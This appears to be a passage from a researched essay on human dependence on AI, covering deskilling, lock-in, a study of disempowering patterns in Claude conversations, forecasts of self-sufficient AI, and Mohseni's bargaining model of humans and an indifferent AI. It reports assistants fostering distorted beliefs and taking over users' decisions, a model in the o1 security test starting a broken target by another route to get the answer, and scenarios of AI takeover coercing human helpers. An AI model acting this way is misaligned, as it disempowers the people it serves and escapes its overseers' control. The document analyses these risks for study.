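- People gain expertise from routine work and simulated practice, and gain none from checking AI.
- Checking gets cheaper in proportion to expertise.
- Wages and checking budgets do not respond to a shortage of experts.

Some evidence supports the assumption about routine work. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and coauthors that documents falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This decline does not show that fewer people will become experts, since some may learn elsewhere.

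A junior programmer who reviews AI-written code all day surely learns something, so the assumption that checking teaches nothing seems too strong. If she learned as much as she would by writing the code, reviewing would largely make up for the lost practice, but Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt this. Even motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without losing attention, and operators told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Shen and Tamkin's results fit a middle position, in which people learn from AI's work if they make the effort to understand it.

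If experts became scarce, their pay would probably rise too, and more people would want to train. That would help only if trainees had somewhere to practise, and it would take years. Catalini and colleagues favour simulated practice as the remedy, and they expect AI to make it much better than today's training. In the example, people would have to spend 30 per cent of their working time on simulated practice to keep expertise at its old level, and somebody would have to pay for that time.

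The model also depends on people doing the checking. Firms could instead use one AI system to check another, which would soon be far cheaper than using people. Catalini and colleagues assume that the checker would share many of the first system's blind spots, so the firm would gain confidence but not much safety. They do not estimate how often different systems make the same errors. If systems rarely share errors, a shortage of human experts would do less damage.

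### Records and habits that tie people to one provider

A person can keep every skill and still find it expensive to switch AI assistants. Suppose a bookkeeper has spent three years teaching an assistant how each of her clients likes their accounts done, and a new assistant would need 40 hours of her time to reach the same level. If an hour of her time is worth 50, switching costs her 2,000. Her provider can charge her up to 2,000 more than an equally good rival before she gains by switching. If she could export the records and needed only 5 hours to set up the new assistant, that amount would fall to 250.

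Dorri and Zwick, who applied Emerson's theory to the history an AI assistant stores about its user, expect the assistant to be hard to leave partly for psychological reasons, because people may come to believe that they cannot manage without its memory of their past decisions. They predict that this will most affect people with little confidence in their own memory, and that an assistant used for work, health and family life will be harder to leave than one used for a single purpose. The history also matters in a dispute, since the provider can produce a log of what the customer said while the customer may have no comparable record. Rights to move data between providers should, in their view, reduce the lock-in, although such rights would not help someone who has lost a skill.

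Habit can make people dependent on an AI system even when it holds none of their records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 on software developers who were unwilling to work without AI. Their unwillingness doesn't show that they had lost the ability, because people often refuse to do things the slow way when they still know how. But developers who won't work without AI get no practice at it, so they may become unable to later.

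### What people hand over in conversation

People also ask assistants for judgments about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations instead of reading them themselves. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

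The researchers looked for three patterns: the assistant encourages false beliefs, makes moral judgments on the user's behalf, or takes over personal decisions and actions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe forms of the other two patterns were rarer still. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

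Most of these figures measure risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Both percentages are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not come back to say so.

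Sharma and colleagues rated dependence on Claude separately. In the most serious cases, people consulted Claude before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no functioning support from other people. The harmful patterns appeared more often among more dependent users, but dependence need not be the cause, because a person in crisis may both rely on an assistant and be easier to mislead.

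In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated, these patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who choose to rate conversations may have changed over that year, so use in general may not have followed the same trend. Users also rated conversations with these patterns more positively than average, so a company that trained its models simply to please users could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

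The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It can show that someone asked Claude to write a difficult message, but not whether that person could still have written it alone.

### When a lost skill matters

Tools have always replaced skills, and people have mostly been better off for it. Sharma and colleagues accept this, giving the example that someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. Evidence from medicine also supports the argument. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. If hospitals refused such help to keep radiologists in practice, some women would be diagnosed later. But with AI support, radiologists read fewer scans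 and so get less practice.

The argument fails when people need the lost skill to check the tool or to work without it. A hiker can check a GPS position against a landmark and carry a paper map, so it hardly matters that she can't read the stars. A crew in mid-ocean has no landmarks, so if its satellite signal fails, it needs the stars or another independent way to find its position. Similarly, anyone who doubts a calculator can use another one, but a programmer who doubts AI-written code has to be able to debug it. Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in debugging.

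People still need to be able to do the work without AI, even if they know that it makes mistakes. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez also describes one in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

People who keep their skills may still be unable to check an AI system's work. Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Old skills may therefore be more useful for doing the work without an AI system than for checking a very capable one.

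A society can keep a skill even if only some of its people do. How many people need to keep it depends on how soon others would need their help. American states could call back retired COBOL programmers during the pandemic, but a water utility whose pumps are failing needs someone on site who has recently run them by hand.

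## How much do AI systems still need people?

Today's AI systems would soon stop running without people to repair the power grid and replace broken parts. People and AI systems therefore still depend on each other, even if a single programmer or utility could withhold little. The table lists what AI systems need and who supplies it.

| What AI systems need | Who mostly supplies it now |
|---|---|
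| Electricity | Power plant operators, line crews, grid engineers |
| Chips | Chip designers, factory technicians, equipment makers |
| Raw materials | Miners, refinery workers, drivers |
| Buildings | Construction crews and electricians |
| Repair | Data centre technicians and equipment contractors |
| Data | People who write, demonstrate tasks or rate answers |
| Research | Researchers and engineers, with growing help from AI |
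| Money | Customers, investors and lenders |
| Legal permission | Governments, courts and sometimes unions |

### How much of this work machines already do

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, but they still need technicians. 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reported in November that machines handle most silicon wafer transport at Samsung, while people maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* adds that workers still unpack products and move materials between floors, and that in older plants they push wafer containers on carts.

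Samsung wants its factories to run autonomously by 2030. It plans to test robots in its chip plants in 2027 and start using them in 2028, according to 이. The work is at an early stage. Maintenance procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung has to standardise them before a robot can take over (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*).

Robots have also begun to handle parts inside servers. At a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026, one company's robot inserted optical modules of the kind data centres use, and another's plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. But swapping a part is easier than working out which one has failed.

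Much less is known about how much electricity, mining and construction still need people. Energy companies use forecasting and monitoring tools, but people still do the physical repairs. Globaia, an online atlas of AI's physical supply chain, maps 109 stages, including 32 where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply, but it doesn't count the workers at each stage. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step. Automation has a similar limit, because a chip plant that runs without technicians still stops if the substation that powers it fails and nobody repairs it.

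Robots still depend heavily on data from people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites a report by the robot maker Figure that its humanoids completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. But supplying data gives people little lasting leverage, because a company can keep using the recordings it already has after people stop making more.

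In research, AI has so far mostly made engineers faster. Mynavi News' *半導体設計をAIエージェントが自律化、TSMCが「AI Design Kit」で目指す生産性向上* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expects AI agents using its new design kit to raise productivity three to five times in digital chip design and up to six times in analogue design.

AI systems need money and legal permission only because people own things and can enforce rules. Hyundai's union, worried about a humanoid robot called Atlas, has declared that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). No engineering advance removes the need for this agreement, but the need would disappear if no people were left to object.

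### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asks when AI could do without people altogether. Her post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Such a population would first have to maintain its power stations and data centres. It could then make more copies for a while by running its software more efficiently, but eventually it would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power plants to run them. To keep growing, it would need new science to find substitutes for scarce materials and to protect itself against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

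AI systems might still need people for jobs that the systems are capable of doing. Suppose AI systems could run a power plant through robots, but people had kept that job for themselves. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. People could therefore delay AI self-sufficiency by limiting which jobs they hand over. Cotra doubts that they will do so for long. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will probably delay them by no more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist.

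Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. The danger could begin earlier, since AI systems could take control before they are self-sufficient and persuade or force people to do the remaining work.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficient AI to take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never arrive. Lee has reported on robots for years and has learned to expect delays. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about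 to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company behind them has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere.

### Robot hands and robot repairs

Lee's first doubt is about robots' hands. Today's humanoids can walk and dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands have many touch sensors to help with this. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots far more useful. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection that robots lack the sensors even to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras.

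A Chinese factory provides some evidence for both sides. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng, a wheel-bearing maker. At first the robots could not hold parts steadily, but after about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments to their grip and software, they succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. Training apparently solved much of what had looked like a problem with the hands, as Cotra would expect. But the robots only load and move parts, and they need 35 to 40 seconds for a job that takes a skilled worker about 15. A 2 per cent failure rate would mean a failed attempt roughly every half-hour, so somebody has to stay nearby.

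Lee also doubts that robots are durable enough. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying, however good its software is. He argues that for most tasks it is cheaper to bolt a simpler robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it boxes of parts.

Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate the trend if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he didn't think reliability was as predictable. Ten years ago the driverless taxi company Waymo could handle about 99 per cent of cases, but forecasting when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard.

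A rough projection shows how much durability matters. Suppose manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year. By the end of 2036 they will have built about 100 million, which is the low end of the number Lee thinks necessary and almost exactly on Cotra's schedule. But if each robot lasts only a week, one fifty-second of a year's output is working at any moment. Reaching 100 million working robots then takes about seven more years, by which time factories would be making more than 5 billion a year. Customers would have stopped buying long before that, so output would have stopped doubling.

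Lee also wondered whether living tissue has advantages that steel and plastic can't match, since a cut finger heals by itself. Cotra answered that very capable AI systems might skip humanoid robots entirely and direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out but thought it could take decades. Robot sales provide almost no evidence about this possibility, so slow progress in robotics would not be a reason to dismiss it.

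### What technicians know and manuals leave out

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. AI systems without that knowledge would face the same difficulty.

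Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could rediscover the rest by reading textbooks and experimenting, even if they did the job badly at first.

Companies have started on the first of these. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026) describes how TSMC packages its process rules and design guidelines for AI agents, but most of this material was already written down. A Samsung project is closer to Lee's example. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Samsung shares live production data through a platform that about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined, and that it also uses the data to train an AI system. The data could show which settings tend to come before a fault, though perhaps not everything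 an experienced technician notices.

Lee also questioned the profit motive, saying that if a plant would not run much faster without people, automation would save only their salaries. Cotra and Collier replied that the profit would come from building more plants, for which there aren't enough trained workers. News since then supports them. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* cites an estimate that American chipmakers could have up to 157,000 unfilled jobs by 2030. Rival chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly working on a common charging standard for factory robots, which suggests they expect to use many of them.

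The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that making chips takes thousands of obscure components, and that automating the production of any one of them may not pay. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on these production jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

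Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. But they disagree about how far that number could fall. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a sizeable AI population with only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks it would take vastly more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile supplied something essential, someone would have to work there.

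Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 sites, and each needs one person on hand day and night for the 1 per cent of jobs its robots can't do. Covering every hour of the week takes four or five people per site, so the total is 400,000 to 500,000, even if most of them are idle most of the time. If repairs could wait three days, a travelling crew could look after dozens of sites, and the total might fall to the tens of thousands. AI systems could also abandon much of the modern economy, since they would need food and clothing only for their human helpers. Lee's figure seems too high if AI systems reorganised production around their own needs, but more plausible if they took over the economy as it is.

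### What would change the forecasts

Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines stopped taking over more of the work behind AI. Lee is watching the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but mostly through specialised machines, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential.

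Evidence from 2026 supported Cotra's forecast on the first of Lee's tests. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC. They earned $740 million from them, or about $30,000 per robot. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in October, and customers could receive some in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

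Much less evidence exists on repair, and it favours Lee. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that reliability is still a central obstacle for Tesla, which is keeping this year's robots for its own tests. A Figure robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and helped to build more than 30,000 cars, but Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes most deployments of humanoids in factories as trials. The warehouse operator GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if its tests succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Volvo has begun training humanoids in Belgium to place parts in two fixtures, but eWeek's *Volvo's Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* notes that the company has published no performance figures.

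Factories may also change to suit the robots. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had, say, bigger knobs. UDN's *台積電運用 AI 策略解密 資訊長提下世代機器人應用2關鍵* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief information officer wants equipment designed so that robots can maintain and resupply it.

### Milestones short of self-sufficiency

Well before AI can do without people, it may need far fewer of them, or need them for different things. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides this progress into three stages, which can apply to any industry:

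- **Adequacy:** output no longer falls to zero if people stop working.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if people stopped taking part, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

AI independence is the fraction of full output that AI could produce with no human contribution. An industry reaches adequacy when this fraction first rises above zero, and no major industry has done so. Modern farms would lose well over 90 per cent of their yield without machines and all of it without people. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the yield depends on both people and machines. Even if AI production reached adequacy, it would not be self-sufficient if chips wore out faster than machines could replace them.

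Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and thinks it may already be close. She expects parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Producing chips and power without people would come later, because AI systems would first need enough robots and other machines that they could operate.

Cotra and Lee also discussed a world in which AI still needs human bodies but not human expertise. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system would tell them what to do. Lee thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do. He hoped people would refuse to live that way.

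### Needing hands without needing judgement

These forecasts suggest that AI systems may still need people for physical work after they no longer need human judgement. Workers would then have less leverage, because employers could replace them more easily.

Suppose a chip plant loses 10 million a day without its 100 maintenance technicians. If training replacements takes 300 days, a walkout costs the plant 3 billion, or 30 million per technician. Now suppose an AI system can guide any healthy newcomer through the repairs after three days' practice. The plant still needs 100 people, but a walkout costs it only 30 million, or 300,000 per technician, so the technicians have lost 99 per cent of their leverage.

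They could regain some of it if the newcomers refused to replace them, but this gets harder as the number of people needed falls. If an AI population needed only a few thousand helpers, almost all of the world's billions of people would have to refuse. Cotra worries that in a hostile takeover, a few thousand people might be coerced into helping, or might even volunteer.

In May 2026, Samsung's chip workers showed how much leverage skilled people can still have. Their union had grown from about 6,300 to more than 76,000 members in seven months, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). They threatened to strike during a worldwide shortage of memory chips and won bonuses averaging about $340,000, Jacobs reports in *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*. Record profits also helped, since Samsung had far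 more to share than usual.

Saleem reads Samsung's automation plans as an attempt to escape this leverage. It is doubtful that this was the original motive, because Samsung announced its goal of autonomous factories before a trade show in March, two months before the deal. But the bonuses gave Samsung another reason to continue, and it will probably try first to automate maintenance, which still needs skilled technicians.

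## Does being needed protect people's interests?

Samsung's chip workers won their bonuses because the company could not make memory chips without them. Several economists hope that people in general will keep some of this leverage, however capable AI becomes. As long as AI systems and their owners need something from people, they will have to offer something in return.

Mohseni calls the hoped-for relationship an enduring mutualism, using biologists' term for a partnership that benefits both species. By this standard, people must end up better off than they were before AI. This is a demanding test because being needed doesn't guarantee a benefit. For example, an employer can badly need its workers and still pay them very little.

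### People as complements to AI

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when AI helps workers do new things, they "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power", at work and in politics. If AI instead copies what they already do, they lose that power to whoever controls the technology.

Workers mostly gained over the past two centuries. Median hourly pay has grown more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but demand for air travel rose so much that the number of pilots grew.

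Brynjolfsson also explains why useful knowledge has given workers a say in decisions. A company cannot own what is in an employee's head, so it has to keep the employee willing to use it. Once that knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place. Samsung's use of production data to train an AI system could transfer some of its technicians' knowledge into software.

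Brynjolfsson worries that engineers, managers and policymakers are too keen on automation, and he does not assume that AI will keep complementing people. A fully automated economy could still distribute income widely, but people who lived on those payments would have little power to prevent cuts.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task. He makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026.

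His argument rests on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than another producer would. Suppose an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000, but the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200, and anything else she could do with the hour is worth less. If the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient and she does other work, they produce less than $1,200. The AI is better at both jobs, but the human doctor has the comparative advantage in medicine.

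This works because computing power is limited and human thinking uses none of it. Readers told Smith that computing would become so cheap that the limit would not matter. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI, so somebody would still have to decide which came first. He added that if average income reached $10 million, rich people would hardly notice paying $2,000 to see a doctor.

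Comparative advantage determines who should do which task. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it implies nothing about how much people earn, how many jobs there are or who gets the gains. A person has a comparative advantage in something even if the pay is too low to live on.

Pay depends on the price of the computing that could do the same job. If patients can buy an AI appointment for $5, a human doctor who is no better cannot charge $10. In Smith's example, the computing is too valuable to use for medicine. But if chips became so plentiful that the least valuable use of computing earned only a few dollars an hour, the doctor would have to compete with that price. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do. People still earn something, but they can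 no longer charge a premium for their skills.

In other models, how people fare depends on the work they do. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose labour complements AI gain throughout the transition. Wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, though in one version of the model these wages later stabilise as a share of the economy and start to rise again. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows that a person who is good enough at coordinating other workers, including AI ones, could earn more than a far more capable AI. But in its plotted example, the wages of both coordinators and ordinary workers fall as AI improves.

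### Competition for land and energy

Smith acknowledges that a limit on computing protects people only if nobody can turn the resources they live on into more computing. Suppose the food, land and energy that support the human doctor cost $60 for each hour she works. If a data centre could earn $300 from the same resources, its owner could bid the price of those resources above the $200 she earns. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she could no longer afford what she needs to live.

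Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles appeared, but the land for their stables and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable for other purposes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same objection more strongly in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that both workers continue to exist. It shows that two countries can gain by trading instead of leaving each other alone, but not that trade is always more profitable than taking the other side's land. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native American labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

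Smith is more hopeful for two reasons. First, turning energy into computing is very hard, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little. If chips stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy, data centres cannot simply use people's electricity to run more AI. Second, he expects governments to step in before people starve, and he now presents his post as an argument for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use. So Smith and Yudkowsky largely agree about the economics, but Smith's hope depends on someone being able to enforce those limits, which comparative advantage does not ensure.

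### A model of the bargain

Mohseni's model goes beyond jobs to the share of all resources that people would end up with. Humanity and an AI population divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI population gets the remaining 1 − x.

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s measures how much they can do with a given amount. The payoff rises quickly when people have little and flattens out when they have a lot. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s by making people more productive, so they can reach the baseline with a smaller share, which Mohseni calls x_h. With this payoff, x_h equals 1/s. If AI makes people four times as productive with the same resources, they need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

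The AI turns each unit of resources into κ units of whatever it is trying to achieve, so κ is its capability. It is fully productive only if people receive at least a minimum share, x̄, which keeps workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, its output drops to a fraction θ of what those resources would otherwise produce. The fraction θ represents AI independence.

How the AI ranks the possible deals depends on its alignment, α:

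AI payoff = (1 − α) × its goal output + α × the human payoff

At α = 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at α = 1 only about people.

Without a deal, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI baseline, either through fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy, and the AI gets what it could produce alone with all the resources. The two sides settle on the Nash bargain, as the water utility and its vendor did, except that the AI's gain has weight p and people's gain has weight 1 − p. The weights reflect advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments.

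The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands | 4 |
| x_h | Share that restores the pre-AI baseline | 0.25 |
| x̄ | Share that keeps people productive | 0.1 |
| δ | Part of the baseline people lose without a deal | 0.5 |
| θ | AI independence | 0.5, then 0.8, then 1 |
| α | Alignment | 0 until the AI is fully independent |
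| κ | Capability | 1, 10 or 100 |

### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with no care for people will give them resources only if their help is worth more than it costs. With people's help, it produces κ(1 − x). Alone, it produces κθ. It therefore gains only if x is below 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h, and they contribute only if it is at least x̄. Both sides can gain only if

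θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In the example, the limit is 0.75. The AI's capability cancels out because it multiplies both what the AI produces with people and what it produces alone by the same factor. So a much more capable AI could still be a good partner if it remained just as dependent on people.

At θ = 0.5, both sides would be better off than without each other if people got any share between 25 and 50 per cent. But people might not get a share in that range. Without a deal, their payoff would be only 0.316, half the baseline, so they would be willing to accept much less than 25 per cent.

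With equal bargaining power, people would get 26 per cent of the resources and a payoff of 0.650, slightly above the baseline. Their payoff would fall below the baseline if the AI had more than about 54 per cent of the bargaining power. An AI with nearly all of the power would give people only the 10 per cent of resources that keeps them productive. Their payoff would then be 0.330, about half of what it was before AI, even though the AI would lose half its output without them.

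Better fallbacks would help. If people could keep 80 per cent of the baseline without a deal, the same AI would have to leave them at least 0.506. They would still be worse off than before AI, but by much less.

If AI independence rises to 0.8, the AI produces 80 per cent of its full output alone. It will therefore give people at most 20 per cent of the resources, which is less than the 25 per cent they need. The two sides would still make a deal, because even the minimum share is better for people than no deal, but the best payoff people could get is 0.551.

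This is also Mohseni's reply to the argument from comparative advantage. If people have useful work to do, θ is below 1, but the value of their work to the AI must also exceed the share they need to be as well off as before.

Mohseni also traces a path on which independence, bargaining power, capability and people's losses from a breakdown all rise together. Exchange stops keeping people above the baseline when the AI is only about 34 per cent independent, because its bargaining power has grown. The limit on independence alone would have ended this protection only at about 67 per cent. Mohseni chose the path for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But they suggest that counting the jobs AI still needs people for could make people seem safer than they are.

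### When the AI needs nothing from people

At θ = 1, the AI loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to people and gets nothing back. It will keep them above the baseline only if it cares about them or they can make it worse off.

Suppose first that people have no way to impose costs. Leaving them the share x_h costs the AI κx_h in goal output and gives them the baseline payoff, 0.632. The AI must care enough about people to make that worthwhile, so its alignment has to be at least

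κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

In the example, this minimum rises from about 0.28 when capability is 1 to about 0.80 at 10 and 0.98 at 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit it leaves to people, so it has to care more about people to leave them the same amount.

These minimums hold however the two sides split the gains. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs even more alignment, about 0.40, 0.87 and 0.99, because it decides almost alone how much to give. It stops giving once it values using the next unit for its own goal more than it values the benefit to people.

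People could also protect themselves if they were able to harm the AI when it refuses a fair deal. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its full output. If they could always destroy 3 units, that would be enough against an AI with capability 10, which would lose 30 per cent of its output, but not against one with capability 100, which would lose only 3 per cent. The threat therefore has to grow with the AI's capability. Mohseni does not count the resulting peace as a mutualism, since the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

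### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim that people will eventually need near-perfect alignment depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources must become increasingly valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. About 42 per cent of them required alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it did not grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but the difference shows that the claim depends heavily on this assumption.

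*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI goals will probably be insatiable. An AI may have many goals that are easy to satisfy, but one that can always use more resources is enough to make it want more. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend extra resources on checking the colour and guarding the car.

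Yudkowsky also expects AI companies to train systems to be persistent, because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that the model had to break into failed to start, so the model found another way to start it and made it print the answer. The test is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but weak evidence of a desire for unlimited resources, since the model was still trying to complete the task it had been given.

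Some unintended goals of AI systems may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers should consider satisfying them, within limits, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative system into an opponent. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less as they gain more. Such a system would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it might also prefer a modest payment to a rebellion that could fail.

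It is unclear whether developers can reliably train such a preference into very capable systems. Even if they can, *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that the preference would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. An AI that values its last unit of resources only slightly still has a reason to take it if it loses nothing by doing so. The conclusion fails completely only if the AI reaches a point where it wants nothing more, or if it cares at least a little about people.

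The particular values of α shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. Counting the same output in units a tenth as large would raise κ from 10 to 100 and the minimum alignment from 0.80 to 0.98, although nothing about the AI had changed. The trend is still meaningful as long as the units stay fixed. In the example, each tenfold increase in capability means that the AI must give ten times as much weight to people relative to its own goal.

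The sharp threshold for human productivity matters most for the result about strong bargainers. The AI in the example can limit people's share to 10 per cent because a larger share would not make them more productive. Suppose instead that their contribution grew in proportion to their share until their share reached 40 per cent. At θ = 0.5, a completely selfish AI with all the bargaining power would then give them 30 per cent, because the larger share would make them more useful to it. Their payoff would be 0.699, above the baseline.

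This could describe an economy that depends on educated people with good health care and working institutions. It would fit less well if AI needed people mainly for manual work and could guide any newcomer through a repair. In either case, an indifferent AI would never gain from giving people more than 1 − θ, so a smoother threshold would not keep exchange going once AI was nearly independent.

Another assumption favours the AI. If talks fail, Mohseni normally lets it use all the resources while people still keep part of their old payoff, but people need some resources to have any payoff. In the example, they need at least 9.5 per cent of the total to keep half the baseline. That would leave an AI with θ = 0.8 only 90.5 per cent, with which it would produce 0.724 of its full output alone. It would therefore accept a human share of up to 27.6 per cent, slightly more than the 25 per cent people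 need.

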